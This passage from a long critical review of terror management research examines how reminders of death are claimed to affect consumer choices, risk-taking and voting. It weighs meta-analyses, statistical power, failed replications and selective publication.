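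| 0.75 | Burke, Martens and Faucher's 2010 average | 79% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 0.37 | Chen and colleagues' advice (r = .18) | 27% | 95% | About 120 |
| 0.17 | Schimmack's 2026 estimate | 10% | 40% | About 540 |
| 0.07 | Many Labs 4 | 6% | 11% | About 3,200 |

The top row may explain why researchers kept using small groups for so long. If the published average had been right, 28 people per group would have been almost exactly enough. But the published average was high partly because the groups were small, so anyone who used it to plan a new study would have chosen another small sample.

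Chen and colleagues suggest 200 people per group, about seven times the usual number, which gives a 95% chance of success if the effect is 0.37. Schimmack thinks the chance would be less than 50%, which fits the 40% in the third row. A failed study of that size would be good evidence against an effect of 0.37 but weak evidence against one of 0.17. Researchers who want informative null results should therefore plan for the smaller effect and recruit more than 1,000 people in total. That is feasible, since Sætrevik and Sjåstad recruited 784 online in a single day.

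Many Labs 4 tested only worldview defence, so its estimate of 0.07 may be too low for other outcomes. But its interval excludes 0.37, so the recommended assumption looks too optimistic, at least for worldview defence.

### Reviews of social norms and consumer choices

A smaller group of similar studies should be easier to interpret than 800 varied ones. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of the idea that a reminder of death makes people follow whichever norm is on their minds. If so, someone who has just read about the importance of helping others should become more generous after thinking about death, while someone who has read about self-reliance might not.

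The review covered 64 effect sizes for the combined influence of the reminder and the norm, which averaged g = 0.34 (interval 0.26 to 0.41). After correction, the estimates ran from −0.36 to 0.15, and several did not differ significantly from zero. The correction methods disagree here too, and −0.36 is probably an overcorrection of the kind seen with PET. But even the highest corrected estimate is less than half the original average. Brian Burke, who led the 2010 review, co-wrote this one, so hostility to the theory is unlikely to explain the low estimates. Burke and his colleagues now want large preregistered experiments that first check whether the procedure makes people think of the intended norm.

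Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues (2025), in *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain*, reviewed 112 experiments on money, possessions, brands and donations, and pooled 125 effect sizes from those with enough data. The average effect was g = 0.21, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.28. It was 0.13 for wanting more money or goods, 0.22 for generosity, and 0.29 for preferring domestic or old products. They describe the effect as small but reliable.

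They did not check for publication bias, which makes "reliable" hard to justify. They searched for dissertations and asked authors for other work, and they explain that the studies had no common hypothesis that a bias check could assess. That makes a check difficult, but they could still have examined whether the smaller studies reported larger effects.

Their own counts suggest selective publication. Of the 71 studies whose authors predicted an overall effect of the reminder, 47 reported a significant one, including seven that went against the theory. If the true effect is 0.21, a study with 60 people per group, roughly typical of this sample, would detect it about one time in five. Arendsen and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need 357 people per group for a good chance of detecting it, and only two of the studies were that large.

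Among the 41 studies whose authors did not predict an overall effect, only 11 found one. The authors may have been good at predicting, but some may have written their predictions after seeing the results. Arendsen and colleagues describe two experiments on attitudes to a Mercedes. In one, the researchers predicted and found that people reminded of death liked the car more because it was a luxury, although this happened only when others could observe them. In the other, the researchers predicted and found that people reminded of death liked it less because it was new.

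A reviewer who gives a plus sign to every result that matched its authors' prediction would count both experiments as successes. This complicates Schimmack's argument that large effects in the wrong direction are imaginary because nobody reports them. If the theory can predict either direction, effects in opposite directions can both appear as positive numbers. Arendsen and colleagues avoided some of this problem by fixing the expected direction for each type of outcome, which may be one reason their uncorrected average is so far below 0.81. Their average for greed and materialism was slightly negative, at −0.12.

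The moderators were no more consistent. The 112 experiments tested 52 different moderators, and only five appeared in more than one paper. Self-esteem is central to the theory, but only two of the seven experiments that tested general self-esteem as a moderator found that it changed the effect. Both came from the same paper, and another experiment in that paper did not find the same pattern.

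## Risk tolerance

Psychologists who study risk argue that after thinking about death, people take risks that make them feel good about themselves. Much of their argument relies on self-esteem, which rarely changed the effect of a death reminder in the consumer experiments.

These researchers measure several things and call them all risk. Some record driving speed in a simulator or ask people how recklessly they would drive. Others have people choose between a sure sum of money and a gamble with stated odds, or play a card game in which they discover the odds for themselves. Many also ask whether people would prefer a small sum soon or a larger one later. This measures patience, although waiting is also risky for anyone who might die before being paid. Health researchers look at smoking, drinking and lack of exercise, whose harm builds up over decades. Someone who rides a motorcycle may keep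 all her savings in the bank, so a finding about one kind of risk may not apply to another.

Terror management theorists can predict either more or less risk-taking in any of these, because people may protect themselves while thinking about death and later do whatever they take pride in.

### Driving and military service

Much of the evidence that reminders of death increase risk taking comes from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. *The impact of mortality salience on reckless driving* (1999), by Orit Taubman-Ben-Ari, Victor Florian and Mario Mikulincer, reports four studies with 603 participants, who were male soldiers aged 18 to 21 according to the paper's Hebrew-language listing. The soldiers said how much driving mattered to their self-esteem, and then half of them were reminded of death. Some studies asked how recklessly they would drive, and others measured their speed in a simulator. Compared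 with the control group, the reminder increased risk taking only among soldiers whose driving mattered to their self-esteem. In the fourth study, half the soldiers were told that they drove well, and this praise removed the effect. The theory predicts this, since a man who has just been praised for his driving has less need to prove himself at it.

The same team then tested a reminder of death that a road safety campaign might use. Taubman Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer (2000), in *Does a threat appeal moderate reckless driving*, showed half of their 109 participants a film about road trauma and the others a neutral film. In one study, people who had seen the trauma film said they would drive less recklessly. In the other, people who had seen it drove faster in a simulator. Both effects appeared only among people who cared about their driving.

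If both results are right, campaigners who relied on questionnaires would judge the film a success while it was making people speed. But each study had only about 14 people who cared about driving in each film group, and the measures may differ simply because people who have just watched a film about road trauma know what they are supposed to say about reckless driving. The result also fits the theory poorly, because death reminders made such drivers more reckless in the 1999 studies, whereas here their stated intentions became less reckless. A defender could say that the film kept death in people's conscious thoughts and so made them protect themselves, but then it should have slowed them down in the simulator too.

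A later study, Taubman-Ben-Ari and Findler's *Reckless driving and gender*, asked 206 young men and women how willing they were to drive recklessly. A reminder of death raised that willingness only among men who tied driving to their self-esteem. If half the participants were men and half of those men tied driving to their self-esteem, the finding depends on about 50 people.

Taubman–Ben-Ari and Findler (2006), in *Motivation for Military Service*, also studied a risk that young Israelis really face. They recruited 156 male students who were due to join the army within a year. The students wrote about their own death or their favourite food, filled in a questionnaire about television to create a delay, and then answered questions about army service, such as whether they would join a combat unit. Writing about death had no significant overall effect. Among students with above-average self-esteem,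 those who had written about death scored 53.3 for motivation, against 50.2 for those who had written about food. Among the other students, those who had written about death scored slightly lower (48.4 against 50.7), but this difference was not significant.

The researchers report a significant difference among the confident students, but their test statistic is 3.63, and an ordinary two-sided test would require about 3.90. The evidence that the effect depends on self-esteem is stronger, because that test does reach significance. Even so, the study is weak evidence about appetite for danger. Several questions concern pride in serving and whether everybody should have to serve, so the confident students may have been defending a value that most Israelis share. They also expected more physical hardship after the reminder, so they probably had not convinced themselves that the army would be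 easy.

### Card games and savings accounts

Hart, Schwabach and Solomon (2010), in *Going for broke*, used the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks without knowing what is in them. Two decks bring large wins but even larger losses, so players who keep drawing from them lose money. The other two bring smaller wins but leave the player ahead. People who had thought about their own death drew more often from the losing decks.

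This could mean that they wanted bigger wins, or that they were slower to learn which decks lost money, perhaps because they were distracted. The early draws are guesses, and a player who stays with the losing decks knowingly accepts a bad bet only later in the task. A gamble with stated odds would avoid this problem. *Going all in* (Schwabach, 2009), an undergraduate thesis that Hart supervised, reports the same pattern on the same task, but it may describe some of the same data, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

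A reminder of death seems to make people more cautious with savings. Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and Kesebir (2013) argue in *Saving Can Save from Death Anxiety* that savings give people a feeling of control over the future, which protects them from the fear of death. In their first study, 120 Polish adults each listed the benefits of either good weather, spending a windfall on luxuries or saving it, and then answered twelve yes-or-no questions about fear of death. The weather group averaged 7.1 fearful answers, the spending group 5.8 and the saving group 4.6. Fear of the dentist did not differ significantly between the groups.

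The other three studies tested the idea in reverse, by reminding people of death and then asking what they would do with money. Everyone solved a crossword before the money questions, because the theory requires a delay.

In the second study, 92 Poles chose between saving up for a television and buying it on credit, among other options. About 49% of those reminded of death chose to save, compared with 24% of the control group. However, the printed percentages are possible only with 45 people in the control group and 47 in the death group, and the text gives 47 and 45. Either the group sizes or the column labels are misprinted. If the labels are wrong, the reminder made people less likely to save.

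The remaining studies make a misprint in the sizes more likely, because the reminder of death increased saving in both. In one, Poles divided 10,000 zlotys (about $3,330) between saving and spending. The 44 who had been reminded of death saved 6,386 zlotys on average, and the 44 others saved 4,818. In an online study, 81 Americans divided $10,000, and those reminded of death saved $7,622 on average, compared with $6,635 for the others. These differences are about half a standard deviation, and a study with roughly 40 people per group would detect an effect that large only about three times in five. Nobody's own money was at stake, and the American study excluded 18 of its original 99 participants because their answers did not add up to $10,000.

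Kelley and Schmeichel's *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* (2015) reports that people who had written about their own death were more willing to wait for a larger sum of money than people who had written about dental pain. Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, first recalculated the original discount rates (how much less people value money they must wait for) because they found an error in the published figures. The corrected difference was still significant, at 0.58 standard deviations. They then ran a preregistered replication online with 189 people, who each had to write at least 300 characters. Those who had written about death were no more patient than the others, and if anything slightly less so (p = .088). The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the original size.

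### A theory that predicts more risk and less

Terror management researchers have also found that reminders of death make people want luxuries. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people reminded of death expected to spend more on clothes and entertainment, took more for themselves in a forest-management game, and showed more interest in Lexus cars and Rolex watches. Supporters of the theory explain both these results and thrift by saying that wealth buffers the fear of death. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues concede that it would have been reasonable to expect people to live for today, but they argue that saving is a better buffer than spending, and that earlier researchers had never made people choose between the two.

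The role of self-esteem also changes from study to study. In the original theory, high self-esteem protects people, so reminders should affect them less. In the army study, reminders affected only students with high self-esteem, and Taubman–Ben-Ari and Findler suggested that they saw service as a way to feel still better about themselves. Schwabach cites earlier work in which reminders made people with high self-esteem take more risks and people with low self-esteem take fewer. In his own experiment, both groups took more risks, as he had predicted. A handbook chapter, *The terror management underpinnings of risky behavior*, adds that self-esteem tied to a specific activity also matters, which gives researchers another variable to choose from.

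Health behaviour is also hard to interpret. The consumer researchers Ferraro and Shiv mention an experiment in which reminders of death made people more determined to exercise, and surveys after the September 11 attacks in which people reported more overeating, drinking and smoking. Terror management theorists could say that some people get their self-esteem from being fit and others from drinking with friends. *Fear Appeals in Anti-Knife Carrying Campaigns* applies this reasoning to warnings aimed at young people. Someone who sees a poster about fatal stabbings may first deny that he is in danger. Later, when the thought has faded, he may feel a stronger need to live up to his friends' standards. If his friends admire people who carry knives, the warning could make him more likely to carry one.

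All of this is plausible, but unless researchers predict beforehand which people will take more risks and which will take fewer, the theory can fit an increase, a decrease or no change. The driving studies come closest to making such a prediction, because the researchers measured how much driving mattered to each person and expected an effect only in people to whom it mattered a lot.

The four original studies averaged about 150 people each, and repeating them convincingly would take many more. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to assume an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. If a reminder of death raised speed by that much among the half of drivers who take pride in their driving, and did nothing to the rest, an experimenter would need about 900 people for an 80% chance of showing that the two halves differ. With Schimmack's estimate of 0.17, the experimenter would need about 4,300.

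### Poor childhoods and news of violence

Researchers have tested one claim about death and risk often enough to judge it fairly well. Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards*, reported that signs of danger make people who grew up poor take more financial risks and people who grew up rich take fewer.

Griskevicius and colleagues drew on life history theory, which biologists developed to explain why some organisms reproduce early and often while others grow slowly and invest heavily in a few offspring. In a dangerous place, an animal that waits may die before it reproduces. They think childhood conditions lead people towards a faster or slower strategy, which may not show until something in adult life suggests danger. People with a fast strategy then prefer a chance of a big win now, because they may not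 live long enough for small, safe gains to add up. This explanation does not depend on people fearing death or defending their self-esteem.

The reminder was different too. Students read an invented *New York Times* story, "Dangerous Times Ahead", about rising violence and death in the United States. The control group read about a man looking for his lost keys in the first experiment and nothing in the other two. The students then made a series of choices, such as between a 50% chance of $800 and a sure sum that rose in steps from $100 to $700. To measure patience, the researchers offered a choice between $100 tomorrow and a larger sum, from $110 to $170, in 90 days. Students also rated statements, such as that their family had usually had enough money. In the last experiment, they reported their family's income instead.

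In the second experiment, the interaction between the news story and childhood wealth explained 17% of the variation in how often students chose the gamble, which is a lot for a single story in a sample of 71. The result for patience was much weaker. Griskevicius and colleagues obtained p = .048 with a directed test, which makes it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. An ordinary two-sided test gives about .078.

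Pepper, Corby and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, repeated the second experiment three times in Britain, following plans published beforehand. They adapted the story for British readers, replacing shootings with stabbings. Childhood wealth made no significant difference to the story's effect in any of the experiments, or when they pooled all 393 participants. Their smallest sample, 72 students, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained about 10% of the variation, so it should have detected the original effect on risk. The original effect on patience was smaller, and only the two larger samples had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

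Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that the changes to the story might explain the failure. In a pilot test, British students who read the changed story found the world as dangerous as American students had after reading the original, but less uncertain. They rated the story as only moderately convincing. The original may have had the same problem, as a reviewer whose comments PeerJ (2017) published with the article doubted that many American students had believed it. Pepper and colleagues also looked for the predicted pattern among readers whom the story had persuaded that the world was unsafe, but did not find it. These readers took fewer risks whether they had grown up rich or poor.

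The largest replication is *Childhood Poverty and Its Impact on Financial Decision Making Under Threat* (2025), by Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker, in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*. They preregistered the study and recruited more than 1,000 American adults online. According to Dolan's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking* (2025), people who had grown up poor took slightly more risks after reading about violence. The difference from those who had grown up rich was statistically significant but amounted to less than one extra gamble out of seven. There was no such effect on patience. University of Colorado Boulder's *How does growing up poor influence financial decision-making* (2025) reports that childhood poverty explained less than 1% of the differences in risk taking, and that Decker doubted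 it would make a meaningful difference to anyone's decisions.

The table shows the evidence that the story affected people differently depending on how rich their families had been. The p-values are two-sided, and some were recalculated from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Different effect on gambles? | Different effect on patience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, experiment 1 | 97 students | Yes (p = .01) | Not measured |
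| Original, experiment 2 | 71 students | Yes (p < .001) | Borderline (p = .078) |
| Original, experiment 3 | 44 students | Not measured | Yes (p = .009) |
| British replication 1 | 72 students | No (p = .38) | No (p = .76) |
| British replication 2 | 159 adults online | No (p = .87) | No (p = .18) |
| British replication 3 | 162 adults online | No (p = .44) | No (p = .93) |
| American replication, 2025 | Over 1,000 adults online | Yes, but very small | No |

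Gladstone and colleagues suspect that age explains part of the difference in results, because their participants averaged about 40 and the original ones about 20. Among their younger participants, those from poorer families showed a slight tendency, after reading about violence, to prefer getting money sooner. But Pepper and colleagues found no effect in their first sample, which was as young as the original. Robins's (2026) master's thesis, *Examining the Interactive Effects of Time Perspective and Life History on Decision-making*, also used college students and found no effect of the story.

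The effect on gambles may be real but is far smaller than the first experiments suggested, and the effect on patience has not reappeared in any of these repeats. The underlying theory, life history theory, is harder to reject because it can explain opposite results. Tunney and Raybould failed to reproduce a related finding, that pictures of a recession make people from poor families less patient, but they doubted that this counted against the theory. If such people take money sooner, a theorist can say that scarcity taught them to take what they can get, and if they wait for more, that it taught them to hoard.

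Reminders of death seemed to make people more patient in Kelley and Schmeichel's experiment and some people less patient in the 2011 experiments. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* suggests that writing about one's own death puts people in an abstract, future-oriented frame of mind, whereas a threat to the whole community makes them focus on immediate survival. This explanation was reasonable when both effects looked solid, but neither has held up well, so there may be no contradiction to explain.

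### Disasters, violence and bereavement

Real encounters with death could still change attitudes to risk even if laboratory reminders fail to, because reading a short news story is a much weaker experience than living through an earthquake or losing a friend. Some economic studies of such encounters find large, lasting changes, though not always in the same direction.

Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, used a national survey of the same people before and after the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan. Men who had experienced stronger shaking became more willing to take risks and gambled more, and the change in their willingness to take risks was about as large five years later. Women showed no such pattern. Cameron and Shah (2015), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, had people in rural Indonesia play games of chance for real money.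 Those who had recently suffered a flood or earthquake played more cautiously than others. The Japanese study is stronger in one respect, because it compares people with their own earlier answers.

A disaster can destroy homes and jobs as well as remind people of death, and losing money changes attitudes to money by itself. In *When the Going Gets Tough*, young adults reminded of their poor economic prospects were more likely to gamble. FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful replication and no failures for *Stuck in Time*, a study of sudden income loss. The team that ran the replication tried to reproduce many findings about scarcity and mostly failed, but three of its four successes involved making people feel short of money and then giving them a financial choice. Griskevicius and colleagues open their paper with a New York mechanic who had grown up poor and began spending his savings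 on the lottery after the September 11 attacks. State lottery sales rose every year after 2001, but consumer spending fell after the attacks, so some of the new players may have been worried about money.

Fear is a separate influence on risk-taking. In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) asked some Afghans to recall a frightening experience before choosing between gambles and sure payments. Recalling fear strengthened the preference for certainty among people who had been exposed to violence. Because the researchers controlled who recalled what, they could vary fear without changing people's losses. Researchers can also induce fear without mentioning death. In *The impact of stress on financial decision-making* (Robinson et al., 2015), people played the Iowa gambling task under threat of electric shock. The effect of the stress depended on their symptoms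 of depression and anxiety, so fear alone does not affect everyone's choices in the same way.

Survivors may also have learned to expect more danger. Cameron and Shah found that Indonesians who had been through a disaster thought another one more likely, and argue that people who expect more danger have good reason to avoid extra risks. Lost income did not fully explain the Indonesians' caution. Expectations also seem to have mattered in the pandemic. Angrisani, Cipriani and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Preferences at the Time of COVID-19*, ran the same experiment with professional traders and students before and during the outbreak, and on average neither group's attitude to risk changed. The paper concludes that investors demanded higher returns for holding risky assets because they now expected worse outcomes.

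Bereavement comes closer to isolating the effect of death, because it usually involves no damage to property. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues describe research by Liu and Aaker in which young people who had lost someone close to cancer put more money into long-term funds than others did, and preferred activities described as long-term goals. Liu and Aaker think the loss made these young people more aware of the life ahead of them. Zaleskiewicz and colleagues add that saving may also have eased their fear of death. Neither explanation has much to do with appetite for risk, and families that paid for cancer treatment may simply have learned the value of savings.

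People with a higher risk of dying seem to show the opposite pattern. *People who are more likely to die seem to care less* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on two studies of life insurance customers, in which those whom insurers rated as higher risks were more impulsive and more focused on the present. This could be because they sense that time is short, but insurers base their ratings partly on habits such as smoking, and impulsive people are more likely to smoke.

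## Political preferences

Psychologists make three main predictions about how a reminder of death affects voting, and the predictions differ most clearly for liberals. If people respond by defending their own worldview, a liberal should support the liberal candidate more strongly. If threat pushes everybody to the right, she should move towards the conservative. If threatened people cling to the status quo, she should prefer the candidate who would change least, whatever that candidate's politics.

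### Who should gain votes

As Bäck, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Threat, voting and candidate support. The impact of mortality salience*, terror management theorists predict that both liberals and conservatives will defend their worldviews.

The idea of a conservative shift comes from the psychologist John Jost and his colleagues. They argue that conservatism combines resistance to change with acceptance of inequality, and that both are comforting when the world seems dangerous because people can rely on familiar arrangements and powerful authorities. Jost also helped develop system justification theory, which holds that people want to see their society as fair, sometimes even when it treats them badly, and that threats strengthen this wish.

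In 2016 Spee Kosloff and colleagues pointed out that keeping things as they are is not always a conservative policy. If the left is in power, a frightened voter who wants stability might vote for the left. Bäck and colleagues call this the psychological status quo hypothesis.

Recent American presidential elections help to separate the predictions, because the conservative candidate has not always been the one who stood for continuity.

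| Prediction | 2004: Bush, a conservative president, against Kerry | 2012: Obama, a liberal president, against Romney | 2016: Clinton, from the governing party, against Trump, a conservative outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview defence | Liberals move to Kerry, conservatives to Bush | Liberals move to Obama, conservatives to Romney | Liberals move to Clinton, conservatives to Trump |
| Conservative shift | Everyone moves to Bush | Everyone moves to Romney | Everyone moves to Trump |
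| Status quo | Everyone moves to Bush | Everyone moves to Obama, if they think he stands for the existing order | Everyone moves to Clinton |
| What experimenters found | A large move to Bush | No clear change | A move to Clinton |

### Bush and Kerry in 2004

The most dramatic results come from George W. Bush's first term. In *Deliver Us From Evil* (Landau, Solomon and colleagues, 2004), 97 students at Rutgers University wrote about either death or watching television. They then completed a mood checklist, read a short literary passage, and read a paragraph praising Bush and the war in Iraq. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the paragraph was 2.09 among those who had written about television and 4.16 among those who had written about death.

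In a second experiment, 74 Rutgers students wrote about death, the September 11 attacks or an upcoming exam. Writing about death or the attacks raised support for Bush by a similar amount. In a third, 157 students in the Brooklyn College cafeteria wrote about death or intense pain, then rated either Bush or his Democratic opponent, John Kerry. Students who had written about pain rated Kerry higher, and those who had written about death rated Bush higher, including on how likely they were to vote for him.

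Ogilvie, Cohen and colleagues (2005) found the same reversal in *American Roulette*, a study of registered voters in late September 2004. Kerry was well ahead in the control group, but Bush was ahead among those who had thought about death. They suggested that unconscious worries about death after September 11 may have helped Bush win re-election.

These results are a problem for worldview defence, which predicts that the students in Landau and colleagues' experiments, most of whom leaned liberal, would move towards Kerry. Terror management theorists responded by giving more weight to charisma, arguing that a leader with a grand vision makes anxious followers feel part of something important. In an experiment with invented candidates, summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, four of 95 people voted for the charismatic candidate after thinking about a control topic, and 31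 did so after thinking about death. Some voters found Bush charismatic, but he was also the sitting president and an advocate of military force. Landau and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of these qualities.

The size of the effects is hard to believe. The first experiment's statistics imply a difference of about 2.2 standard deviations, while the same writing task raised death-related words by about 0.17 in Rife and colleagues' 22 laboratories. If ordinary reminders of death had effects this large, passing a cemetery would change a voter's opinion of the president.

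### Pooling the political experiments

*Death Goes to the Polls* (Burke, Kosloff and Landau, 2013) combined the experiments on political attitudes and found an overall effect of r = .50 (d of about 1.15). The effect was r = .35 (d of about 0.75) for worldview defence and r = .22 (d of about 0.45) for a conservative shift. Both were significant, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

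*The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 31 experiments with 3,162 participants. The experiments included 15 tests of worldview defence and 21 of a conservative shift.

These averages do not settle which hypothesis is right. A reminder of death cannot generally make liberals both more liberal and more conservative. Burke and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on circumstances, such as which political values are on people's minds. That is possible, but the published results would look the same if researchers could publish a shift in either direction as support for a theory. The experiments had only about 100 participants each, so selective publication has probably inflated these averages too.

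Jost and colleagues also object that in more than half of the experiments, researchers inferred people's ideology from a single issue, such as capital punishment or religious martyrdom. Some of those issues concern death directly, so a reminder of death might affect opinions about them without changing anyone's ideology.

### Obama and Romney in 2012

In *Mortality Salience, System Justification, and Candidate Evaluations* (2016), Sterling, Jost and Shrout repeated the 2004 procedures a month before the 2012 election. They ran four experiments, three online and one in college classes, and pooled the data from roughly 560 participants. The control topics were again intense pain and a favourite television programme.

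Participants rated Barack Obama and Mitt Romney on a five-point scale. Obama's average lead was 1.20 points among those who had written about death and 1.35 among the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .35). Voting intentions did not differ either. Sterling and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.14. The interval is centred on −0.03, so one of the signs is probably a misprint, but either way it excludes 0.23, the smallest effect they cite from the 2004 studies.

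The reminder of death did not produce the polarisation that worldview defence predicts. Among liberals, Obama's lead was slightly smaller after the reminder (2.51 points against 2.84), and conservatives barely changed. This also counts against the explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Political Effects Of Existential Fear* that reminders of death tend to polarise people as the memory of danger fades. Eleven years after the September 11 attacks, the memory should have faded enough for polarisation to appear.

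The results did not support charisma as an explanation either. Both liberals and conservatives rated Obama as more charismatic than Romney, but writing about death did not make charisma matter more to participants, whether or not the candidate shared their politics.

Sterling and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference from 2004, including the distance from the attacks and something peculiar to Bush. They also suggest that each side may have seen its own candidate as the defender of the existing order. Liberals who thought the American system was fair liked Obama more than other liberals did, and conservatives who thought so liked Romney more. They had not predicted this pattern, however, and it varied across their four samples. If voters choose for themselves who stands for the status quo, the status-quo hypothesis is also hard to distinguish from worldview defence, because both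 predict that people will move towards their own side.

Jost, one of the main proponents of the conservative shift, co-authored the study, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain why it found no shift.

### Clinton, Trump and two invented candidates

Bäck and colleagues ran their first experiment online a week before the 2016 election. They expected Hillary Clinton to benefit if people wanted continuity, since she had been First Lady, a senator and Obama's Secretary of State, while Trump had never held office. The 484 participants wrote about either death or a visit to the dentist and then said how they would vote.

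Writing about death raised support for Clinton by 11 percentage points (interval 4 to 18). This result contradicts the conservative-shift hypothesis and fits the status-quo hypothesis. However, the sample leaned liberal, and the researchers concede that worldview defence might explain the overall result. Clinton would also have been the first woman president, so she represented change as well as continuity.

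The estimated increase in support for Clinton was 17 points among independents, 34 among Republicans and 5 among Democrats, and only the first two were significant. The researchers describe the effect as strongest among moderates and independents, but they found no significant difference in it between liberals, moderates and conservatives. The Republican estimate comes from 68 people, and its interval runs from 3 to 65 points. Taken literally, it means that writing two short answers about death moved about a third of Republicans to Clinton in the last week of a bitter campaign, which seems implausible.

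In April 2019, Bäck and colleagues ran a better test, with 1,514 people and two invented candidates. One was a legislator with decades of experience who wanted to continue the previous administration's most successful policies. The other was a businessman who had never held office and promised major reforms. Both were 56-year-old men, and the researchers varied whether each was a Republican or a Democrat. Each participant read about one candidate and rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 1 to 100.

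None of the three hypotheses passed its main test. People preferred the experienced candidate by 7.1 points whether they had written about death or about the dentist. Under the status-quo hypothesis, the preference should have been larger after writing about death.

Bäck and colleagues nevertheless report support for the status-quo hypothesis among independents. Independents who wrote about death preferred the experienced candidate by 14 points, while those who wrote about the dentist had almost no preference. The researchers call this result preliminary because their test of whether the effect differed between parties was not significant (p = .09).

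### What a subgroup finding is worth

The result for independents is significant in one condition but not the other, which does not show that the conditions differ. The published figures imply that the reminder widened independents' preference for the experienced candidate by about 13 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That difference is borderline significant before any adjustment for the researchers also having looked at Democrats and Republicans.

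The first experiment was even more likely to produce a chance finding, because it divided people both by party (Democrats, Republicans, independents and others) and by ideology (liberals, moderates and conservatives). It makes sense that independents would be easier to influence, because their party loyalties are weaker, but it would also have made sense for strong partisans to react most, because they have the most invested in their worldview. An explanation that comes after the result therefore adds little to the evidence.

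The group that appears to respond to reminders of death differs between studies (see table). *Ideology, fear of death, and death anxiety* (Castano, Leidner and colleagues, 2011) reported five studies comparing Jost's account with terror management theory. According to Jost and colleagues, the reminder strengthened liberal preferences among students who were already extremely liberal.

| Study | Who seemed to respond | Direction |
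|---|---|---|
| Landau and colleagues, second Bush experiment | Liberals more than conservatives, after a reminder of September 11 | Towards Bush |
| Castano and colleagues | Extremely liberal students | To the left |
| Sterling and colleagues, two samples of four | People who thought the American system less fair | Away from Obama |
| Bäck and colleagues, 2016 | Independents and Republicans | Towards Clinton |
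| Bäck and colleagues, 2019 | Independents | Towards the experienced candidate |

A true theory could produce all of these patterns if circumstances matter enough, but so could chance combined with freedom to choose which groups to examine. *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) found little evidence that people's political responses to threat differ by personality, which makes it less likely that a stable type of person explains the shifting results.

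A preregistered study could settle the matter for independents, the only group to show a similar result twice. It could recruit only independents and use the same two invented candidates. About 450 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one from 2019. Significant effects found in small groups are usually overestimates, so it would be safer to plan for half that effect, which would take about 1,800 people.

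### Lasting fear of death

Lasting death anxiety could shape political views even if a momentary reminder does nothing.

*Death, ideology, and worldview* reports three studies that tried to separate the two. The first tested a reminder of death in an experiment with 186 Swedish adults, and the second asked 354 Swedes about their fear of death. Both linked existential threat to resistance to change and to normativism, roughly the view that people earn their worth by living up to external standards. Threat was associated with more right-wing views mostly among left-wingers.

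The researchers then preregistered a repeat of the first study in the United Kingdom and found no effect of the reminder on ideology among 319 people, or on broader worldview among 199. When they pooled their experiments, the reminder had a marginal effect on normativism and nothing else. The link with lasting death anxiety remained, although they did not repeat that study in Britain.

Other research suggests that the link is weak or depends on the country. Jost and colleagues found 33 tests of whether people who fear death are more conservative. In 14 they were, in four they were less conservative, and in 15 there was no significant link. Weighted by sample size, the average correlation was .02, with an interval that includes zero. Leaving out one very large American survey raised the average to .06, but even then fear of death would account for less than half a percent of the variation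 in ideology.

Even a strong correlation would not show that fear of death makes people conservative, because the influence could run the other way. PsyPost's *How are ideological rigidity and political conservatism connected to death anxiety* describes a study in which conservatives in one sample were more afraid of punishment in the afterlife. The most likely explanation is that conservatives are more often religious and some religions teach people to fear hell, in which case their beliefs produce the fear.

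A third factor, such as age, poor health or living in a dangerous neighbourhood, could also affect both how much people fear death and how they vote. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they have measured. The experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, which should make the people who write about death and the people who write about the dentist alike in every other way on average. Researchers can't randomly assign a lifelong fear of death. The nearest equivalent would be to give some anxious people therapy that reduces the fear, then check months later whether their political views had shifted relative to those of people still waiting for treatment.

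### Does threat make people conservative?

Jost and his critics disagree about the political effects of fear and threat in general, as well as those of reminders of death. Jost and colleagues reviewed 134 samples with 369,525 people in 16 countries and concluded that fear and threat give conservative parties and ideas a small to moderate advantage.

They counted 45 tests of whether reminders of death make people more conservative. Fourteen supported this, six went significantly the other way and 24 found nothing significant. The weighted average was r = .08, or a d of about 0.16, which would put the typical person reminded of death to the right of about 56% of the control group. That is around a third of the shift Burke and colleagues estimated. The average includes a very large Swiss study of people who had lost relatives or friends, which was not an experiment with a writing task. Without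 it, the correlation is .11.

A standard check found no sign of publication bias, but 13 of the 24 null results came from unpublished work by a single critic, Jarret Crawford. A search limited to published work would have missed them, and there may be other unpublished null results.

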